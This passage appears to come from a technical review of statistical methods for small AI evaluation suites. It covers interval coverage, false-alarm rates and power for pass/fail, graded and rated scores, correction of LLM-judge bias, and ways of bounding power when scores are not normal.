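Bowyer and colleagues simulated pass/fail suites of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true pass rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and generated 200 suites of each size at each pass rate. For every suite they computed the usual normal-based interval,

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed pass rate, and counted how often it contained the true one. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower still with fewer questions.

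Part of the error comes from using 1.96 instead of the larger t cut-off, and the rest comes from the pass/fail scores. The exact theory assumes that the sample mean and S are independent, but in a pass/fail suite the mean determines S. If a model passes every question, S is zero and the interval shrinks to the point 100%, which misses the true pass rate unless the model never fails.

In this design, it is easy to calculate how often that happens. When every pass rate is equally likely, so is every number of passes from 0 to n, and a share 2/(n + 1) of suites therefore has identical results throughout. The binomial distribution then gives the exact coverage for each cut-off:

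| Questions | Suites with identical results | Coverage with 1.96 | Coverage with the t cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 76.9% | 79.4% |

At 10 questions, the t interval raises coverage by only 2.5 percentage points. No cut-off could raise it above 81.8%, because some suites have a standard error of zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero. At 100 questions, the results within a suite are all identical in 2% of suites. These suites account for about 1.9 points of the 2.5-point shortfall in coverage, and the t cut-off would recover less than half a point.

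The 92.5% is an average, and coverage varies with the true pass rate. With 100 questions, the normal interval has 94.3% coverage when the true pass rate is 50%, but only 86.7% when it is 98%. Safety evaluations often test models that handle 98% of dangerous prompts safely.

Bowyer and colleagues also found collapsed intervals in real results. Their examples include a 20-question benchmark in which a model spells out strings using 26 tools that each type one letter, and a 15-question mathematics competition. Some intervals in these examples also went below 0 or above 100%. With 20 questions, an interval goes above 100% whenever the model fails one, two or three of them.

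Other intervals avoid both problems. The Wilson interval, introduced in 1927, contains the true pass rates that are compatible with the observed one, using a standard error computed separately for each candidate rate. Its width is never zero. For the 35 Cybench challenges that Claude Mythos Preview solved without a failure, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 90% to 100%.

### Related questions and pairs of models

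Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, with each group's pass rate varying around the model's overall rate. For small suites, coverage was too low for both the simple normal interval and the interval with Miller's correction for grouping. The correction has to estimate the correlation within groups from the same few questions.

The simulated grouping was strong, with an average correlation of about 0.6 between two questions in the same group. If groups are roughly equal in size, Miller's results imply a correlation of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. The simulated grouping is therefore similar to DROP's but stronger than that of the other two benchmarks.

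For comparisons on shared questions, Bowyer and colleagues drew pairs of correlated normal values and counted a model as passing a question when its value was above zero. They set the mean of each model's values to give the intended pass rate. The normal-based paired intervals again covered the true difference too rarely in small suites. In further runs with fixed pass rates, these intervals did about as well as the Bayesian alternative when the two models were equally good, but worse than it as the gap between the models grew.

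The Bayesian intervals combine the data with a starting assumption about the pass rates, here that all values are equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend them because their coverage was close to nominal in every setting. However, the main simulations favoured these intervals by drawing the true pass rates from the same distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When the researchers drew pass rates from narrower distributions, the intervals were often too wide, though this improved quickly as the number of questions rose.

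In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues try t intervals for the difference in pass rate between two models tested on separate questions. These had better coverage than the normal intervals, but with very few questions they were more than 1 wide. Bowyer and colleagues dismiss them as useless because the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the truth. That is true only for a single pass rate, since a difference between two pass rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. An interval of width 1 therefore rules out half the range, though it still gives very little information.

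### Pass/fail, graded and rated scores

Arawjo tested many more methods and score distributions to choose the defaults for evalstats. The simulations covered 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, 14 distributions of graded scores between 0 and 1, and 13 distributions of ratings from 1 to 5. Some graded distributions were smooth and symmetric, while others were extremely skewed or had 70% of their scores at exactly 0 or 1. To test intervals around one model's average score, Arawjo drew 2,000 suites for each combination of distribution and suite size.

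The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals across the shapes. The bootstrap intervals are based on how much the average varies across resampled suites. The logit-t method computes a t interval on the log-odds scale, log(m/(1 − m)) for an average m, and converts it back, so the limits stay between 0 and 1.

| Scores | Method | 15 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Normal, with 1.96 | 69.1% | 91.3% |
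| Pass/fail | t | 72.2% | 91.4% |
| Pass/fail | Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% |
| Graded, 0 to 1 | t | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| Graded, 0 to 1 | Bootstrap | 86.2% | 94.0% |
| Graded, 0 to 1 | Logit-t | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | t | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | Bootstrap | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | Logit-t | 96.1% | 95.2% |

The first two rows separate the same two errors as before. With 15 pass/fail tasks, the t interval recovers 3 of the 26 percentage points of missing coverage. Across these 12 pass rates, 26.5% of 15-task suites have all passes or all failures, which limits the coverage of any interval built on S to 73.5%. The t interval's coverage is within about a percentage point of that limit, so it almost always covers the true value when the suite contains at least one pass and one failure.

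With 100 tasks, only about 2% of suites have the same result on every task, yet coverage is still below 92%. The remaining undercoverage comes mostly from suites in which S is too small but not zero. For example, if a model's true failure rate is 5% and it fails only one or two of the 100 tasks, the t interval for the failure rate ends below 5%. Seven of the 12 pass rates are within 10 percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the average coverage depends heavily on such cases.

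Averages over the graded distributions also hide large differences. In the worst combination of shape and size, the t interval contained the true average only 37.6% of the time, while the lowest figure for logit-t was 90.4%. For ratings, the t interval's coverage never fell below 92.7%, so it is much less risky for evaluators who use a five-point scale.

Arawjo then repeated the exercise with real results, treating a model's average over a whole benchmark as the true score and drawing small subsets of tasks. The data came from 15 pairings of a model with a benchmark in a public collection, and from six models that Arawjo ran on nine benchmarks. The t interval did better than it had on the simulated scores. With 15 tasks, its coverage was 86.1% for pass/fail results and 93.4% for graded ones, and with 100 tasks it was 95.3% and 96.6%. A likely reason is that real benchmarks contain fewer extreme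 pass rates than the simulated list. If the subsets were drawn without replacement, that would also raise coverage a little, because 100 tasks can be a sizeable share of a benchmark.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 tasks. The bootstrap cannot help when all the results are the same, because every resampled suite is then identical to the original.

### False alarms and power in paired comparisons

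For paired tests, Arawjo set the true difference at zero to measure false alarms, and at 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations of the scores to measure power. A difference of 0.4 standard deviations of the scores equals 0.57 standard deviations of the paired differences if the two models' scores correlate at 0.75. The Wilcoxon test in the table ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the gains and the losses. The permutation test flips the signs of the differences at random and checks how often the result is as extreme as the observed one.

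| Test | Pass/fail: false alarms | Pass/fail: power | Graded: false alarms | Graded: power | Ratings: false alarms | Ratings: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t | 2.8% | 36.9% | 4.9% | 54.2% | 4.7% | 49.2% |
| Wilcoxon | 2.7% | 35.4% | 4.8% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 47.2% |
| Permutation | 1.0% | 28.4% | 4.8% | 54.1% | 2.7% | 43.2% |
| Bootstrap | 2.9% | 37.0% | 6.6% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 51.5% |

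These figures are averages over all the suite sizes, score shapes and correlations, and the power figures are also averaged over both differences, so they are only useful for comparing tests. The paired t-test does well. On graded scores, its false-alarm rate was between 4.8% and 5.2% at every suite size from 20 to 100 tasks. Its highest rate for any single combination of settings was 9.7%, but each combination had only 300 simulated suites, and the highest of several hundred such rates would be about 9% by chance alone.

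The paired t-test had slightly more power than the Wilcoxon test, and the gap was wider on real graded results (72.9% against 69.6%). Arawjo still made the Wilcoxon test the default for graded scores and ratings. It is slightly more conservative in small suites, does not assume normality and is familiar to many researchers. The simulations therefore give evaluators no reason to give up the t-test for one planned comparison.

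On pass/fail scores, every test gave too few false alarms, because a test can reject only when the two models disagree on several tasks. In a suite of 20 tasks, if the new model beats the old one wherever they disagree, the paired t-test needs four disagreements to reach significance. The exact McNemar test needs six, and its mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, needs five. Tests that need fewer disagreements had more power in the simulations, with 36.9% for the t-test, 33.2% for mid-p and 28.4% for the exact test.

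The favourable false-alarm rates were measured only on symmetric differences between the two models' scores, so they may not hold for skewed differences, which gave many false alarms in classical simulations and in Novak's example. In the simulated null cases, the differences were symmetric because both models' scores came from the same distribution. With real results, Arawjo created null cases by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each task, which also makes the differences symmetric.

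The interval results for pass/fail comparisons also show why an evaluator should check coverage as well as false alarms. Bootstrap intervals wrongly excluded zero in only 2.3% of null cases, but their overall coverage was 78.1%. If two models agree on every task, the interval shrinks to the single point zero, which is correct only if the models are equally good. A developer who finds identical results on 20 tasks would therefore report no difference with apparent certainty, even if one exists.

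The more similar the models are, the more often this happens:

| Tasks on which the models disagree | No disagreement in 10 tasks | In 20 tasks | In 50 tasks | In 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

### Why evalstats stops at 15 tasks

The minimum of 15 tasks is partly a practical choice. Arawjo wanted a cut-off below which the software's results are not guaranteed, and says the simulations only loosely informed it. The same minimum applies to human labels, because Benjamin Eyre and David Madras found that methods for correcting automatic scores work poorly with very few labels.

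The simulations do show why small suites are difficult to use when an evaluator compares three or more models. The evaluator then aims to keep the chance of any false alarm across the comparisons at 5%. With 15 simulated pass/fail tasks, standard corrections such as Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, lowered this chance to 0.2%. A test this strict finds few real differences. Romano–Wolf, a less strict method, resamples the data to account for the correlation between comparisons. On real pass/fail results, its chance of any false alarm was 7.8% with 10 tasks, 4.6% with 15 and 3.1% with 20.

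However, 15 tasks is not a sharp cutoff. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for single pass rates and logit-t for graded averages in suites as small as 10. The right minimum also depends on the scores. An exact McNemar test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance. If two models disagree on 10% of tasks, a suite of 15 has only a 0.2% chance of containing that many, so 15 tasks are far too few for that comparison.

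### Heavy tails and automatic judges

The first two studies used only scores with fixed limits, so they provide little evidence about heavy tails. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) includes a simulation with much more extreme scores. The paper is about comparing translation systems. Human ratings of translations are reliable but expensive, so it uses prediction-powered inference, which averages many cheap but often biased automatic ratings and corrects the result with a smaller set of translations that people have also rated.

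To measure false alarms, they simulated differences with a true mean of zero from Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, used here as a model for the scores themselves. This distribution has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. The simulated human and automatic differences had a correlation of 0.7.

With few human labels, the normal-based test could give too many false alarms, which Gao and colleagues attribute both to the normal approximation and to unstable estimates of the variances and covariance. They also ran a version that used the true variances and covariance, which an evaluator would not know. The permutation test was more reliable. Some of the extra false alarms may come from the normal cut-off of 1.645, since a one-sided 5% test that uses it on 20 normally distributed scores gives false alarms 5.8% of the time.

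This result seems to conflict with classical simulations, in which symmetric heavy tails made the t-test slightly cautious. But besides using a different cut-off, the prediction-powered test uses the human labels to decide how much weight to give the automatic ratings, then treats that weight as known. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the estimated variance too small. Their simulation is therefore not evidence that heavy tails make an ordinary paired t-test too liberal.

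The permutation test's good performance also depends on the simulation's design. The test assumes that the differences are symmetric around their mean, and the simulated distribution is symmetric. Skewed differences could distort its results much as they distort the t-test's.

Gao and colleagues then drew samples from six real translation datasets, each with 20 to 200 human-rated inputs and 800 without human ratings. The normal-based test had more power than the permutation test, especially with few human ratings, though this may be partly because it controls false alarms less well. Without pairing, when the two systems were rated on separate inputs instead of the same ones, the variance of the human-only comparison was 1.16 to 2.81 times as large, depending on the dataset.

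Both studies of automatic ratings found a further error, unrelated to normality. When Gao and colleagues used ratings from a language model without correction, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference in human scores only about 30% of the time. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of false alarms from such judges was highest when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a level researchers call almost perfect. A larger suite makes this worse, because the interval narrows around a biased value. A power calculation based on uncorrected judge scores therefore gives the power to detect a difference in the judge's ratings rather than in human scores.

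Correcting the bias restores valid tests, but the gain in power can be modest. With 30 human labels, 300 judge scores and a squared correlation of 0.4 between the two, the corrected comparison is about as informative as 47 human labels.

### Power predictions and bounds

These studies mainly report on intervals, false alarms and measured power. None of them compares measured power with the power predicted by the noncentral t distribution, and none computes a confidence bound on power. Bowyer and colleagues did not measure power, and Arawjo averaged measured power over conditions with very different predicted power.

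Gao and colleagues came closest to a direct check. They plotted the measured power of their tests against the known true difference for each of the 583 pairs of translation systems in the six datasets. The datasets also include the standard deviation of each pair's score differences, so anyone could add the predicted power of a t-test to the plot and compare it with the measured power.

Testing the bounds would be just as simple for pass/fail scores, and a small case needs no simulation. Suppose two models have equal pass rates and an evaluator uses 20 shared tasks to compute Taylor and Muller's one-sided 95% lower bound on power. The bound should exceed the power that the noncentral t formula gives for the true σ in only 5% of suites. The binomial distribution gives the actual rates:

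| Tasks on which the models disagree | Suites with no disagreement | Suites where the lower bound is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% | 39% |
| 20% | 1% | 21% |

Some of these errors are harmless. If the models disagree on 10% of all tasks and the suite contains one disagreement, the bound on the power to detect a difference of 0.10 is 28%, and the formula gives 27% with the true σ. If the suite contains no disagreements, the bound is 100%.

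## Methods for bounding power without normal scores

A lower bound of 100% from 20 identical results is wrong. Several alternatives to the chi-square method avoid the assumption of normal scores. The methods for pass/fail results are exact, but those for graded scores are either approximate or so cautious that their bounds are almost uninformative for a suite of 20 tasks.

### A single pass/fail rate

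Pass/fail scores have no separate σ to estimate, because the failure rate p determines their variance. The number of failures in n independent tasks follows a binomial distribution, so the power at any chosen p can be calculated exactly and needs no confidence bound. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of at least one failure in 20 tasks is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p when an evaluation finds no failures. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 13.9%, so a developer who sees no failures in 20 tasks can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 14%. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson (1934) limit. If the true failure rate were 13.9%, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 tasks.

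Adding tasks can lower the power of a pass/fail test. Suppose a developer wants to show, at the 5% significance level, that the failure rate is below 5%, and the true rate is 1%. The smallest suite that can show this has 59 tasks, and its power is 55%. With 59 to 92 tasks, the system must pass every one, so power falls as tasks are added, reaching 40% at 92. A suite of 93 tasks allows one failure, which raises the power to 76%.

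Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide. In Arawjo's simulations, however, their coverage never fell below 95%, while the Wilson interval's fell as low as 91%. The extra width is acceptable for a safety claim. The main weakness of Clopper–Pearson intervals is that they assume tasks are independent. If the 20 prompts amount to only four independent ones, the upper limit after a clean result is 53%.

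### Paired pass/fail results

For two models on the same tasks, let q be the share of tasks on which they disagree and Δ the difference between their pass rates. The number of disagreements M is binomial, and each disagreement favours the better model with probability ½(1 + Δ/q). For the exact McNemar test,

power = Σ P(M = m) · P(the test rejects, given m disagreements).

If all m disagreements favour the same model, the two-sided P value is 2 × (½)ᵐ, which first falls below 0.05 at six disagreements. The power to detect a difference of 10 percentage points depends heavily on q:

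| Tasks on which the models disagree | Power, 20 tasks | Power, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 94% |
| 20% | 3% | 54% |
| 30% | 5% | 37% |
| 40% | 5% | 30% |

The exact test is practically useless with 20 tasks, partly because guaranteeing a limit on false alarms removes most of the power that a small suite has. With 20 tasks and 20% disagreement, its false-alarm rate is only 0.5%. The mid-p variant has 8% power and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, and the paired t-test has 15% power and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The noncentral t formula predicts 16% power for the t-test, so it works well here if the evaluator knows q.

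The evaluator usually doesn't know q, but can bound it by calculating a Clopper–Pearson limit from pilot data. If two models disagree on 4 of 20 pilot tasks, the one-sided 95% upper limit for q is 40%. The power of a planned 100-task suite is then at least 30% with 95% confidence, compared with 54% if q is exactly 20%. If the pilot shows no disagreements, the upper limit is 14% and the lower bound on power is about 73%, whereas the chi-square method would give a lower bound of 100%.

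This bound holds for pilots of any size, provided that the tasks are independent and the new pair of models disagrees as often as the pilot pair. The end of the interval for q that gives the lower bound on power depends on the number of tasks, so an evaluator can easily use the wrong one. For 100 tasks, power falls as q rises, so the upper limit gives the lower bound. For 20 tasks, power rises with q, because a higher q makes six disagreements more likely. The safe procedure is to calculate power for every q from Δ to the upper limit and take the lowest value. The range starts at Δ because two models cannot differ by 10 points if they disagree on fewer than 10% of tasks.

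### Simulating from pilot scores

Graded scores have no such formula, but an evaluator can use the pilot's scores as a stand-in for the population:

1. Shift the pilot's differences so that their mean equals the difference worth detecting, here 0.10.
2. Draw as many differences as the planned suite will have, with replacement, and run the planned test on them.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.
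4. For a bound, resample the pilot itself many times, repeat steps 1 to 3 for each resample, and take the 5th percentile of the resulting powers.

The method works for any test and reproduces any skewness, ceilings or clusters of identical scores in the pilot. The simulation option in evalci, by Chandrahas, starts from assumed pass rates and has no equivalent of step 4.

The simulated differences vary too little, because the variance of the pilot scores, treated as a complete population, is (n − 1)/n times S². For the developer's 20 tasks, this raises the estimated power from 56% to about 59%. With a pilot of five tasks and the same S, the estimate would rise to about 66%. Multiplying the centred differences by √(n/(n − 1)) before step 1 corrects the variance.

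Step 4 has a more serious problem, because it depends on how well the bootstrap captures the uncertainty in σ. Even when the differences are normal, the lower bound it gives on power is too high. For 20 normal differences with S = 0.20, a rough calculation gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of a little over 40%, while the exact bound is 34%.

In simulations from Romano and Wolf's *Explicit Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for the Variance with Guaranteed Coverage*, bootstrap intervals for the variance fell short of their nominal 95% coverage, sometimes far short. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the intervals contained the true variance 83% of the time with 10 scores and 91% with 30. For scores that equal 1 on one task in 20 and 0 otherwise, coverage was 40% with 10 scores and 76% with 30. The chance that a sample includes at least one 1 is 40% with 10 scores and 79% with 30, so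 nearly all the failures come from samples with none.

Romano and Wolf also report results for 60 of these rare scores, but the columns in that row are probably out of order. The printed coverage of the chi-square interval is 95%, but the binomial distribution gives 63%, close to the figure printed for one of the bootstrap methods.

Power is even harder to bound when scores have no fixed limits. freerangestats.info's *Actual coverage of confidence intervals for standard deviation* (2016) tested bootstrap intervals on real weekly incomes and found that coverage could be very poor with fewer than about 20,000 observations. Completion times and costs can have similarly long tails, so a bootstrap bound from 20 such observations deserves little trust.

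An evaluator can partly account for rare tasks missing from the pilot by adding them to the power calculation. With 95% confidence, at most 14% of tasks in the population would give a difference below the lowest of the 20 observed, whatever the distribution. The evaluator can therefore include a 14% chance that a difference is a full point lower. This doubles σ from 0.20 to 0.40, and the power to detect a mean change of 0.10 falls from 56% to about 19% by the noncentral t formula. This is a stress test and not a strict bound, since there may also be unseen tasks at the other extreme. It does show how much the estimated power depends on assuming that no task in the population would give a lower difference than those in the pilot.

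A related option is to fit a model to the pilot scores and simulate from it. Some of Arawjo's simulated distributions could serve as templates, such as one with 70% of scores at exactly 1 and the rest spread below it. Unlike resampling, a fitted model can produce scores more extreme than any in the pilot. However, a pilot of 20 provides very little evidence about how often such scores occur, so the estimated power depends on the chosen model. Evaluators who use this method should report the lowest power among several models that fit about equally well.

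### Adjusting the interval for σ

A less laborious approach keeps the noncentral t formula and replaces only the chi-square limits for σ. Douglas Bonett published a widely used alternative in 2006, which Minitab adopted for its software. It estimates the kurtosis from the data and widens the interval accordingly. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits for σ² are

c S² exp(± c z · se), where c = n/(n − z) and se = √[ (k − (n − 3)/n) / (n − 1) ].

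Here k is the estimated kurtosis. Bonett calculates the fourth-power deviations from a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme scores, because outliers pull the ordinary mean towards themselves and so look less extreme. The factor c corrects for small samples.

For the developer's 20 tasks with S = 0.20, an estimated kurtosis of 3 gives limits for σ of 0.146 and 0.304, and limits for power of 29% and 83%. The chi-square method gave 31% and 80%, so the adjustment widens the interval for power only slightly if the scores look normal. With an estimated kurtosis of 6, the power limits become 21% and 94%.

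Minitab's statisticians tested the interval on 10,000 samples per setting. They compared it with their earlier method, which puts an estimated kurtosis into the formula for adjusted degrees of freedom. In the table, the first column of figures is the large-sample coverage of the chi-square interval, and the others are simulated:

| Shape of the scores | Chi-square, large samples | Adjusted degrees of freedom, n = 20 | Bonett, n = 20 | Bonett, n = 100 |
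|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.8% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Normal | 95% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Laplace | 78% | 88.1% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Normal with 20% outliers | 72% | 81.9% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Exponential | 67% | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.6% |

Bonett's interval is clearly better than the chi-square interval for heavy-tailed scores, and it improves with more tasks. With 20 tasks, it still misses σ two to three times as often as it should for the last two shapes. Minitab recommends at least 80 observations when the tails are moderately heavy and 200 when they are heavy. Its software warns users when a sample is too small to check for heavy tails.

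Burch, in *Estimating kurtosis and confidence intervals for the variance under nonnormality*, finds that the choice of kurtosis estimator directly affects how well such intervals perform. This is a serious problem with 20 tasks, because if 19 tasks have the same difference and one does not, Bonett's kurtosis estimate cannot exceed about 22, however extreme that one task is. If all 20 differences are identical, S is zero and so are both of Bonett's limits.

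Niwitpong and Kirdwichai, in *Adjusted Bonett Confidence Interval for Standard Deviation of Non-normal Distributions*, follow Bonett's suggestion to include prior knowledge of the kurtosis, and they replace the normal quantile with one from the t distribution. A developer with task-level scores from many earlier comparisons could estimate the kurtosis from those, if the new pair of versions differs in a similar way. For designs beyond a single list of differences, Bonett (2005), in *Robust confidence interval for a residual standard deviation*, gives an interval for the residual standard deviation that is robust to moderate departures from normality. It applies to the general linear model, which is also the setting of Taylor and Muller's bounds.

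Romano and Wolf guarantee the coverage for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1, at any sample size. They draw a band around the observed cumulative distribution that contains the true one with at least 95% probability, then find the smallest and largest variances among the distributions that fit inside the band.

This method gives an extremely wide interval. With 20 tasks, the band allows for 29% of tasks at each end of the scale. For the developer's differences, which can range from −1 to 1, σ could be as high as about 0.79, and the lower limit on power is about 8%, barely above the false-alarm rate. In Romano and Wolf's simulations, the intervals contained the true variance every time. For scores that are 1 on one task in 20, the intervals were on average as wide as the whole possible range, even with 60 scores.

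For unbounded scores, the method gives only a lower bound on σ and therefore only an upper bound on power. An evaluator who measures completion times can use it to show that a suite has too little power, but not that it has enough. By Bahadur and Savage's theorem, no method can do better without further assumptions.

### Tests that change the question

Another way to handle scores that aren't normally distributed is to choose a test that is less sensitive to non-normality. Its power may be higher or easier to predict, but it often tests a different hypothesis.

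Evaluators often take logarithms of completion times to reduce skewness, so the t-test compares geometric means. Suppose an old version takes 10 minutes on each of 20 tasks, and a new version takes 8 minutes on 19 of them and 100 minutes on the last. The average time rises from 10 to 12.6 minutes, but the geometric mean falls to 9.1. A user who cares about typical speed may prefer the new version, but an operator who pays for the total time will not. The power of a test on the logarithms does not measure the chance of detecting the rise in total time.

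A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores before averaging. This can greatly improve precision when outliers are noise. In the outlier mixture studied by Thompson and colleagues, the large-sample variance of a 20% trimmed mean is about one-fortieth that of the ordinary mean. They agree that trimming helps with extreme scores, but suspect that a fixed amount of trimming wastes power in samples without outliers. They suggest adapting the amount to the sample, but say that researchers still need to check whether this controls false alarms.

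In a safety evaluation, an outlier may be the most important result. If a new version improves by 0.05 on 18 tasks and gets worse by 0.95 on two, its mean score falls by 0.05. A 10% trimmed mean discards the two lowest and two highest differences, leaving an improvement of 0.05 with no variation. High power for a trimmed mean therefore doesn't imply that the evaluation would detect rare failures. A trimmed mean is reasonable when the extreme scores come from faults in the test equipment, such as a crashed server, and the evaluator can confirm this.

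The sign-flip permutation test keeps every score and assumes less than the t-test. Chandrahas's software tries every combination of signs for up to 12 tasks and samples combinations at random for larger suites. With n nonzero differences, the smallest possible two-sided P value is 2/2ⁿ, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six nonzero differences. On pass/fail results, the test is equivalent to the exact McNemar test, which is why the two had identical power in Arawjo's simulations.

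The permutation test's false-alarm rate is exact if swapping the labels of the two versions would make no difference. This is the right null hypothesis for a developer who asks whether an update changed anything, but it is stricter than the hypothesis that the mean change is zero. In Novak's example, where the mean change is zero but one task in 20 gets much worse, 36% of suites contain no worsened task. In those suites, the permutation test gives a P value of about 2 in a million for an improvement. An evaluator would be right to conclude that something changed, but wrong to conclude that the average rose.

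The Wilcoxon test is also sensitive to skewness, and because it uses ranks, it gives a very large deterioration little more weight than a moderate one. Neither test has a simple power formula for graded scores, so an evaluator has to simulate the power, which introduces uncertainty about unseen scores.

### Averaging power over the uncertainty in σ

A Bayesian evaluator treats σ as uncertain, starts from a prior distribution and updates it with the pilot data. The power for a chosen difference then has a distribution too, and its average is the overall probability that the planned test will be significant. For normal scores and the usual uninformative prior, which spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of σ, (n − 1)S²/σ² has a chi-square distribution after the update. The calculation is

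average power = ∫ power(δ̂√(v/ν)) f(v) dv,

where f is the chi-square density and ν is the pilot's degrees of freedom. With S = 0.20 from 20 tasks, the average power of the developer's suite is about 55%, compared with 56.5% if σ is exactly 0.20.

Averaging gives a single, convenient number for planning. Julious and Owen use essentially the same calculation when they require 80% power on average, which took 37 tasks. But the average is not a bound, and it doesn't show how uncertain the power remains after the pilot. If S = 0.20 came from only five tasks, the average power of 20 tasks would still be about 51%, even though the 95% interval runs from 11% to 94%.

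To get a bound, the Bayesian evaluator instead takes a low percentile of the distribution. Under this prior, the 5th percentile is 34%, exactly the one-sided bound from Taylor and Muller's method. The Bayesian bound therefore fails for the same non-normal scores, unless the evaluator replaces the normal distribution in the model.

Pass/fail results don't need such a replacement, because the binomial distribution is exact. In the example, the pilot had 4 disagreements in 20 tasks. With a uniform prior on q, restricted to values of at least 10%, a 100-task McNemar test then has an average power of roughly 52% for a difference of 10 points. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on power was 30%.

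The choice of prior still matters in small suites. After no failures in 20 tasks, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 13.3% for the failure rate, close to the Clopper–Pearson limit of 13.9%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and gives a limit of 9.0%. In Arawjo's simulations, the two-sided Jeffreys interval had good coverage on average, but its coverage fell to 89% in the worst setting. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the data determine the error bars as far as possible, and they warn that a more specific prior can be arbitrary or introduce bias. This warning is particularly relevant to a developer who wants to reassure outsiders, because choosing a prior that favours low failure rates means assuming part of what the evaluation is meant to show.
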